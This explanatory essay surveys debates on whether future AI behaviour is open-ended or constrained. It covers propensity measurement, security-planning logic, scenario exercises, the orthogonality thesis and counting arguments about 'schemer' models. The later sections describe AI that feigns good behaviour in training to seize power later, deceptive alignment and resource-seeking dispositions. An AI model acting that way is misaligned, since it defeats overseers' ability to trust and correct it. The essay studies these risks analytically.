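# Is the future behaviour of advanced AI open-ended, or constrained by what the systems are?

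## What does it mean to call future AI open-ended or constrained?

Researchers, forecasters and security planners disagree about how much anyone can know in advance about the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much strategic analysis assumes that planners cannot rely on any property of future AI systems to limit what those systems will do. Under this assumption, the unconstrained premise, a future system might have any goal, take any action and carry the technology in any direction. Critics answer that companies build AI systems by particular methods, on scarce hardware, in a physical world, and that such facts rule out some behaviour and make other behaviour much less likely. Each such fact about a system or its surroundings is a constraint.

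The choice between these views affects practical decisions. A defence ministry that considers future AI behaviour open-ended has little reason to find out how developers train their models, since nothing it learned could narrow the range of behaviour it has to plan for. If it thinks the behaviour is constrained, it has to name the constraints it trusts and say how long it expects them to hold. Part of the disagreement is also over what "open-ended" means. The term can mean that the abilities of AI have no known ceiling, that its motives could be anything, or that nobody knows where the industry is heading, and evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others.

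### How AI systems are made

Most of the debate concerns successors of today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Developers make these models in two main stages, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. In pretraining, they run huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular task. Post-training then shapes how the model acts. Developers train it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. The reward may come from human judgements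 or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Nobody writes the behaviour out line by line, so people can disagree about what a finished model will tend to do. An agent is a model combined with software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the use of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. The strongest systems of late 2026 have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such feats to become cheap.

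### Capabilities, dispositions and trajectory

A system's capability is what it can do, while its disposition, called its propensity in AI testing, is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and offer tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power.

The two call for different mathematics. More capability never hurts, so the standard model of test-taking has the chance of success rise steadily with ability:

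P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A tendency can do damage in excess or in deficiency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the case of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the long shot, and a system only a little too cautious takes the $10. So for propensities they multiply two curves, one for each edge of the acceptable band:

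P = A σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of the band, and A scales the resulting curve so that its peak is 1.

Romero and colleagues then used prompt instructions to push six families of language models towards a tendency or its opposite, and estimated from one set of questions how far each had moved. The estimates predicted behaviour on tasks outside that set, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that dispositions are real enough to measure and carry over from task to task. It is weaker evidence about the dispositions that training produces, because these tendencies came from the prompt. The gain from combining the two measures was also uneven. On existing benchmarks, it appeared with the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on tests where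 half the questions had no answer in the passage. The instruments are still rough. When a second model rated the new test items blind, it matched the generator's intended range exactly only 30.5% of the time, though it came within one step at both ends for 83.2% of items.

An AI system's capability, what it can do, may differ from its disposition, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is able to draw up the best staff rota but draws up a worse one because it favours one sex or age group. We therefore can't reliably predict what a future AI will do from a list of what it could do, or judge what it could do from its good conduct so far.

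Trajectory means how AI capabilities, dispositions and uses change over time. It describes an industry and a society more than any one machine, so it can stay open even while each system has narrow limits. Genewein and colleagues see four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research. Developers may follow several at once, and there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast for the last.

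*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, first published in Japanese in 2018) treats six constraints as branch points between possible futures. They include whether a machine can redesign itself, how fast it can renew its hardware, and how far ahead of its rivals it must be to dominate them. If machines never learn to act without human instruction, their abilities stop short of the human level. If they do learn but their improvement stalls early, the outcome is an ecosystem of interdependent agents that nobody can switch off. If their improvement doesn't stall, treaties or rivalry may still keep any one agent from taking over, and a single dominant superintelligence appears only if one agent gets past all six constraints. The agents of 2026 make it hard to believe that machine abilities will stop short of the human level. The paper's method has held up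 better, because it makes the openness of the future depend on facts about machines that people could check.

### Four kinds of constraint

Hard limits come from mathematics or physics, and no level of intelligence can remove them. For example, erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which Takahashi puts at about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Takahashi also gives a figure of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a switching operation in a modern computer, some 3,500 times as much, and the limit does not apply to computation that erases nothing. Even an absolute limit can therefore leave much room for improvement. Genewein and colleagues add that a list of such limits is seldom enough to determine whether a superintelligence could perform a concrete feat, such as "curing" ageing.

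Chips, energy, data, money and time are looser constraints. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They also report forecasts that the computing power used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 before energy, chips or data ran out. Over that period, then, scarcity mainly affects how much progress costs and who can afford it. Progress could slow well before energy runs short if investors lose patience and cut funding.

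The dispositions a system acquires in training are an internal constraint on its behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention an AI that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate; it will probably be less persuasive than its skill would suggest. The reliability of such a constraint depends on how easily someone can change the disposition, and the prompts in their experiment changed several.

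A system's behaviour also depends on its access and permissions, meaning which tools, accounts, data and decisions people let it reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its own staff a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's training and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Regulators already treat access as a separate matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers that developers must examine a model's propensities and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

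These constraints differ greatly in how long they last. The laws of physics don't change, but a manager can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon and may have good commercial reasons to do so. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose the ability to direct AI systems, recommends limits on where AI systems work and what they may access, but expects those limits to become undesirable or too difficult to maintain as the benefits of relaxing them grow.

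### Three versions of the unconstrained premise

People who say that future AI "could do anything" may be making a claim about the world, about their own knowledge or about policy.

Taken literally as a claim about the world, "open-ended" means that anything is possible, which is false because there are hard limits. A more careful speaker means that current knowledge doesn't rule out any of the behaviours that matter for security, which is a serious position.

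Calling future AI open-ended can be a claim about knowledge, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to what AI will do. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues write that the future characteristics of AI are unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of the security landscape. They think nobody can currently quantify how much AI will disrupt the expected timetable of scientific advances. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which is about analysing risks from frontier AI, makes the stronger claim that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when analysts cannot even list the possible outcomes.

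As a claim about policy, it means that governments and companies should plan as if anything may happen.

Even if AI could develop in many different ways, it does not follow that nobody can assign probabilities to them. Any ticket in a lottery may win, yet every buyer can work out the odds. AI is not a lottery, but people do estimate the probabilities of its possible futures. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. The two groups are far apart and their estimates may not be good, but both were able to give one. The sceptics about probability also make exceptions. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts imagine catastrophes in detail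 and then attach losses and probabilities to them. Pruet and colleagues say that trends in technology and economics limit the growth of computing power, so one can at least approximate it. Some questions about AI, probably including several of the most important, seem to be ones where we cannot assign probabilities, but this does not seem true of the whole subject.

The claim about policy does not follow either. A meteorite could strike any house, but no building code requires a roof that would stop one. A planner needs a further principle about choice under uncertainty to get from "this could happen" to "prepare for this". One such principle is worst-case planning, which picks a policy by its result in the worst possible case, regardless of how likely that case is.

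Planners who don't assign probabilities can still work with a short list of futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts the coming years into a few capability trajectories and scenarios, including a "take-off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests on five stated assumptions. One is that capability will make no large, discontinuous jumps so long as computing power and research effort grow continuously. If that assumption proves false, the company will at least know which part of its plan has failed, which it would not know if it had planned for "anything".

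Someone may also reject the idea that anything is possible and still support broad precautions, because they find the remaining range of behaviour very wide or poorly understood.

### Unpredictable, unconstrained and unsafe

An outcome can be unpredictable and still fall within a fixed range, like the roll of a die. *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, an article on the defence website SLDinfo, says that Cold War crisis management presumed this about events: particular ones might surprise, but the range of possibilities was bounded. The article argues that AI is ending this kind of predictability, citing indicators that fail and change that outpaces institutions. Both would make events harder to foresee, but neither shows by itself that events can fall outside the earlier range.

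A constraint can work even when prediction has failed. OpenAI concluded from its trouble with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but pausing access to the model did not require anyone to have foreseen the failures. Prediction and constraint may become more closely linked in future. Some researchers use "open-ended" in a technical sense, for systems that keep producing what an observer could not have expected. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current AI falls short of real open-endedness, and warns that the mechanism that would supply it would also make a system hard to constrain.

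Constrained behaviour is not necessarily safe. If training leaves a system with a reliable disposition to seize resources, its behaviour is constrained and largely predictable, but harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes provably causes catastrophe, because people cannot write down everything they care about and the goal leaves something out. Under the same conditions, simple behaviour is safe, and so is random behaviour, even though nobody could predict it. The proof covers only fixed goals of this kind, although according to the paper it applies to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The paper also shows that constraining capability to the right level allows a system with the same flawed goal to avoid catastrophe and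 do valuable work.

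## Who assumes that future AI could do anything, and why?

Long before anyone worried about AI, military planners reasoned from what an enemy might do rather than what it would probably do. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether that makes sense. Much of the current debate about AI repeats this disagreement, but about machines instead of states.

### Possibility and probability in security studies

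Realists in international relations see states as self-interested competitors with no authority above them. Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, argued that this school contains two incompatible theories. In neorealism, the theory of Kenneth Waltz and his followers, states respond to the mere possibility of attack, and a rational state matches the military strength of anyone who might attack it. In the rival theory, which Brooks called postclassical realism, states respond to the probability of attack, and may accept weaker defences for a time if the danger is small and the economic gain is large.

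Neorealists give three reasons why states plan around what other states could do rather than what they probably will do. War can destroy a state. Nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and friendly ones can turn hostile. And a state's only real assurance is its own defences. Brooks replied that a government could accept all of this and still ask how likely an attack was. Neorealists assume that states behave as if they had to be ready for war, even though they don't think war is always likely. In Brooks's view, most of the theory depends on this assumption, which rests on a picture of human beings as fearful.

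Brooks also asked what rule of choice neorealism implies. Under the standard rule, expected utility, a government weights each outcome by its probability. If L(a, s) is the loss from taking action a in situation s, and p(s) is the probability of that situation, the government picks the action with the smallest

Σ p(s) L(a, s)

Brooks suggested that neorealist states may instead follow minimax, a form of worst-case planning. They pick the action with the smallest

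max L(a, s)

where the maximum runs over every situation that is possible. Suppose that defences cost 10 and prevent all loss, while an attack on an undefended country costs 100. A government that minimises expected loss builds the defences only if it puts the chance of attack above 10%. A minimax government builds them whatever the chance, and so never has to estimate it. That makes the rule attractive to anyone who thinks the probabilities are unknowable.

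The neorealist reasons also apply to AI. A future machine's intentions are at least as hard to read as a foreign government's, and losing control of it might be as final as losing a war. Brooks's reply applies too. Realists who reason from probability look for material facts that make attack more or less likely, such as geography, military technology and the economic cost of aggression. For AI, the counterparts would be facts about training, hardware and access. Neorealism is therefore a precedent for the unconstrained premise as a claim about policy, based on how little anyone can know of another's intentions, but it does not support the idea that anything can happen.

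*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) applies the same distinction to AI. It criticises "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to predict how AI and other new technologies will affect security, but acknowledges its appeal. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero. "Possibilistic" thinking, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, avoids this by setting probabilities aside and looking at impacts. For example, a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and exposed hospitals with no spare capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities, which are useful to know about even if such an attack never happens.

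Imagined possibilities can also do harm. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American defence think tank, in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Planning for such attacks put weapons on hair-trigger alert and produced command systems built for speed, and both made accidental use more likely. Their other example is the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. This doctrine fed the alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes. They also warn that vivid detail makes a scenario feel more probable, even though each added event makes the whole scenario less probable.

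Montgomery and Nelson accept much of the claim about knowledge, since they consider the probabilities of different AI conflicts nearly impossible to calculate, but they reject the policy that others draw from it. They propose a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which scenarios avoid major breaks in technological trends and stay close to existing capabilities. A planner who followed this rule strictly in 2020 would have rejected any scenario with agents as capable as those of 2026. The rule keeps out fantasy, but it relies on the assumption that technology changes slowly, which is the point in dispute.

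### What security leaders told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI give the fullest recent statement of the premise as a claim about knowledge. They interviewed senior figures in American national security and some economists, and they thank eighteen people by name, including the heads of RAND and Los Alamos National Laboratory. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers who hear from one side that AI will end the human race and from the other that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought the main difficulty was how well the armed forces absorbed AI, which he believed mattered more to its military effect than the technology itself.

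The paper turns this unease into a table of twelve technical uncertainties, grouped by how AI could change relations between states:

| What AI could change | Examples of what nobody yet knows |
|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | When AI will speed up militarily useful science; how far it will cut the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks |
| The resources behind national power | Whether computing becomes decisive; how much computing the key capability thresholds require |
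| A state's understanding of its rivals | Whether AI can infer secrets from unprotected information; whether major discoveries could happen inside a data centre almost unseen |

All twelve are about what AI will be able to do, what it will cost and what effects it will have, and none is about what an AI system might want. The OpenAI paper is good evidence that well-placed people find AI's capabilities and trajectory very uncertain, but it does not support the idea that AI's motives could be anything.

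Its main illustration is also about speed. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend for their survival on being hard to find. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when the class retired. The example has some basis in current work. Researchers already use AI to pick out the faint magnetic traces of submarines and to search for better superconductors, which could make the sensors more practical, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed superconductor breakthrough at the time of writing. But the tenfold speedup is a supposition, and the example is not evidence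 for it. The example also assumes that faster research would keep finding better ways to detect a submarine.

Pruet and colleagues treat this openness as ignorance that research can reduce. They compare the present with the early Cold War, when theories of deterrence needed technical input from nuclear scientists, and ask AI laboratories to provide similar input on AI. They also call for large studies that measure how much AI speeds up science. They note that the uncertainty about AI is unusual, because nobody seriously debates whether lasers or hypersonic missiles will let small groups undermine states, even though the future of those technologies can't be fully predicted either. OpenAI has an interest in a conclusion that puts AI laboratories at the centre of security planning, but the conclusion is reasonable because the laboratories hold much of the missing information.

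The interviews also don't fit well with neorealism, in which uncertainty makes states prepare for the worst. The fear is that uncertainty about AI is having the opposite effect. When scientists can't agree on whether AI will upset present defences, officials put off costly changes that look premature, which may create what Pruet and colleagues call a period of "false stability".

Pruet and two colleagues from Los Alamos had made a stronger claim a few months earlier in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They conclude that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that the only way to find out is to try. They argue from failures of past forecasts. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in an international protein-structure competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would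 have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved. By a similar calculation, faster hardware alone would have taken about two more decades to deliver the speed of one AI weather model.

These cases show that extrapolating a trend can fail badly, but they are selected from AI's successes. An analyst who had predicted a leap in every science would have been wrong about many. Generous and colleagues expect the largest gains on problems where checking an answer is cheap. They estimate that agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms for a few hundred dollars, while a team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. So even on their account, some discoveries are easier to anticipate than others. Generous and colleagues also briefly extend the premise to motives, writing that a rogue AI would have motivations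 unlike those of human adversaries and "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

The future of AI looks open to officials partly because they hear several confident forecasts at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably go extinct as a result. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. Each camp relies on some constraint. The first, for example, assumes that the operators of a superintelligence will be able to control it. An official who can't tell which camp is right has to consider a very wide range of futures, even though few of the experts believe that anything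 could happen. Better evidence will settle the disagreement if it exists because some experts are wrong, but not if it exists because nobody can know the answer.

### Alien minds and the full range of futures

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *The Problem* (2024), it argues that human minds are a poor guide to what is possible, because evolution has only begun to explore the design space of intelligent minds. For instance, the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The program AlphaGo Zero learned to beat any human at the board game Go in three days, starting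 from scratch and without studying human games. MIRI therefore expects strong AI to fall well outside the human range.

All of this is about capability. MIRI makes separate claims about motives. It says a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. Although MIRI doesn't name the goals, it is confident about the result, so it is making a much narrower prediction than "AI could do anything". Concluding from the strangeness of superintelligence that we can say nothing about its conduct leaves out most of MIRI's argument. MIRI does reason from possibility about timing. In *The Problem*, it doesn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but it also gives a rough probability, saying it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

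*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) states the policy version clearly. It reports that governments must prepare for the "full range" of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. The paper follows a March 2025 exercise in Ottawa, where the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Its 30 scenarios combine five paths for AI capability up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth, with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers.

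They argue for preparing because there is credible evidence that the fastest paths are possible and because the consequences would be large. They write that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for human-level AI or superintelligence within five years, even if the chance of it were only 5%. This argument is more careful than the one percent doctrine, because planning for an unlikely event is different from treating it as certain. The 5% figure is illustrative, but the argument still depends on probability, since it would lose its force if the true chance were one in a billion.

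Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that a superintelligence might be as alien to us as an adult human is to an insect, and that we might be no more able to understand its thoughts than an insect is to understand ours. If so, we could learn little about what it would do through research, which is a much stronger claim about knowledge than OpenAI's. But the comparison is only an image, and it leaves out that people build AI systems, choose their training and test them before release, whereas insects had no such role in making humans.

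The organisers chose five scenarios to examine, favouring extreme ones because they are more challenging and more neglected. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, compared with six of the full 30 combinations. This is a defensible way to find gaps in a government's plans, but Montgomery and Nelson warn that this kind of selection can make people overestimate how likely the chosen futures are. The recommendations also go well beyond contingency plans. One is to prevent anyone in the world from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which needs a stronger justification than a contingency plan does.

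### Why some researchers reject the premise

The best-known alternative view is that AI is a powerful technology that will follow the pattern of earlier ones, such as electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, but they try to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Like Pruet and colleagues, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

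The constraint they rely on lies mostly in society. Before a new capability can affect the economy, companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation, which takes time. Narayanan doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception, according to an interview quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any one model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two researchers found it strange that their essay gained readers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since a single product is weak evidence of how AI will develop. By the same reasoning, the far stronger models of late 2026 don't refute the argument, although they make it more urgent to find out how fast organisations can adopt AI.

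The journalist Derek Thompson made the main objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but he thinks its risks do not. He thinks extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous, are justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee. He is using the same claim about knowledge as a reason for policy.

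Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answered by separating two arguments that readers had treated as one. Slow adoption explains why jobs don't vanish overnight, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. The outcome of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares, so they favour resilience over restrictions on AI companies. They don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm.

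This reply keeps the thesis but makes its limits clearer. Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that the economic trajectory of AI is constrained, at least for some years. They offer a programme of work against misuse, but governments might not carry it out, and they say governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Neither argument establishes what dispositions a very capable system would have.

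Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that intelligence is a resource, which people mistake for a creature. We expect intelligent things to want to survive because every intelligence we have known evolved, and evolution eliminated organisms that failed to preserve themselves. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. A model can reason about goals, even self-preservation, without organising its behaviour around them. Drexler accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and resist interference, but he denies that high capability requires such a system.

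Drexler's alternative copies how large organisations already work. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and other systems criticise them. Humans choose among the plans with advice from AI. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while others monitor the results. No single component runs the whole system, and the critics and monitors make it harder for components to collude. He thinks this arrangement could scale to superintelligence, because better components would improve both planning and oversight.

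Drexler rejects the premise that AI's motives are unconstrained, but he sees the future as open in a similar way, because people have choices to make about AI. He calls humanity's range of options unprecedented. He declines to predict which of them will become real because he thinks people who can influence the outcome should weigh their options instead of estimating odds like spectators.

Drexler makes a strong case that AI would not necessarily have a drive to survive. Evolution explains why animals have such drives, and a machine with a different history need not share them. But it is harder to show that training will never produce them by accident, and Drexler himself lists deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, among the real risks. He regards it as a problem for engineering and governance. The constraint he describes also depends on developers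 choosing it. He concedes that someone may build unified agents that pursue their own goals, and the safety of his arrangement does not protect against a developer who builds something else.

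## Could a future AI want anything at all?

Drexler's case that AI need not have a drive to survive leaves open what it would want instead. People who think it could want anything usually appeal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means roughly skill at finding ways to reach a goal, whatever it is, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's famous example is a superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

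### Possible goals and likely goals

Arbital's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens give us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, so being good at reasoning doesn't seem to require a sensible goal.

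This is a good argument that such a mind could exist, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Applied to motives, the unconstrained premise also requires that training is about as likely to produce one goal as another, or at least that nobody can tell which goals it favours. If training reliably produced one kind of goal, planners could count on that, even though minds with every other kind of goal remained possible.

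People often defend the first claim and then use the second. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this switch makes hostile AI look more likely than the arguments show. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more carefully, to mean only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. That is enough to show that safety isn't automatic. But it is compatible with a 1% chance of failure as well as a 99% chance, so someone who expects bad goals needs a further argument.

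### The counting argument

Another common argument starts from the fact that developers reward a model for what it does and can't directly choose what it wants. A model that behaves well throughout training may have the goal its developers intended, but many other goals would have produced the same behaviour in training and would produce different behaviour afterwards. If training is no more likely to produce the intended goal than any of the others, the model probably has one of the others, because there are so many of them.

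Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines an argument about "schemers", models that behave well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it has a reason to behave well until it is free to pursue that goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest models among those that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

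The phrase "other things being equal" carries most of the argument. The chance that training produces goal g is

P(g) = w(g) / Σ w(h)

where w(g) is the weight that the training method gives to g, and the sum runs over every goal h that fits the training data. Suppose a thousand goals fit and one of them is the intended goal. With equal weights, the chance of getting the intended goal is 1 in 1,000. If the method favours that goal over each of its rivals by 10,000 to 1, the chance is about 91%. The count is the same in both cases. The difference lies in the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

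*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tests this kind of reasoning on a question with a known answer, which is whether training produces networks that overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. A network that works on new data has to compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by the logic of counting we should expect training to produce one.

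One worked example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions, or ways to assign a sum to every pair, has more than 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. After we discard every function that gets any of those problems wrong, the number left still has more than 430 million digits, and the share of those that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet real networks learn to add. Larger networks, which can represent more of the wrong functions, usually do better on new data than smaller ones.

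Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to find such solutions. The networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance outside it, and their settings were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In an example from Belrose and Pope, ordinary training passed many bad solutions and reached one that was 98.5% accurate on new data. This is strong evidence that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits.

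"A random goal" is also undefined until someone specifies how to pick it. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equal-sided triangle whose corners touch the circle. The answer depends on how you pick the chord. It is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

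A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonably defined space of goals. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution favoured them. Friendly goals could likewise be common among AIs if the process that produces AIs favoured them. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to set up such a process.

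### Hazy counting and counting algorithms

Carlsmith's report also contains a more modest version, the "hazy" counting argument, which he finds more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat above human level that has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks.

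Belrose and Pope thought that the overfitting example also refuted the hazy version. Carlsmith replied by imagining a man, Bob, who ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he also went out for the day in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that he played golf. We would have guessed wrong about the golf by counting, but this tells us little about what he eats. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting doesn't show that it avoids scheming. To show that, Carlsmith argued, one would have to find a feature that training favours and that honest models have but schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it isn't clear that honest models are simpler than schemers.

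Carlsmith's reply is a fair answer to the claim that counting arguments provide no evidence. It also weakens Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, and they only briefly sketched why training might disfavour it. But Carlsmith concedes that direct evidence about inductive bias, if we have any, matters much more than the count.

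Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a more technical reply, arguing that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted algorithms. A function is a complete table of inputs and outputs, an algorithm is a way of computing it, and many algorithms can compute the same function. If a network has room for N bits of program and a solution needs only k of them, the other N − k bits can take any value, which gives 2^(N−k) versions of that solution. Short solutions therefore have far more versions than long ones. In the addition example, memorising 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits. If a rule for addition took 1,000 bits, it would have around 2^13,000 times as many versions as the memorised list. Counting algorithms therefore leads to the correct prediction that the network will learn to add.

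Counting algorithms thus passes the overfitting test, but it may still not predict scheming. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that it does, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal is in a certain slot is shorter than an instruction to be helpful, and most goals that could fill the slot are not helpfulness. His argument assumes that the system already knows how to deceive people over long periods, and that its goal is separate from the rest of its reasoning. Belrose and Pope deny the second assumption. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a summary people apply afterwards. Byrnes also acknowledged that deception needs more computation than honesty, which would make schemers less likely if training favours solutions that run quickly.

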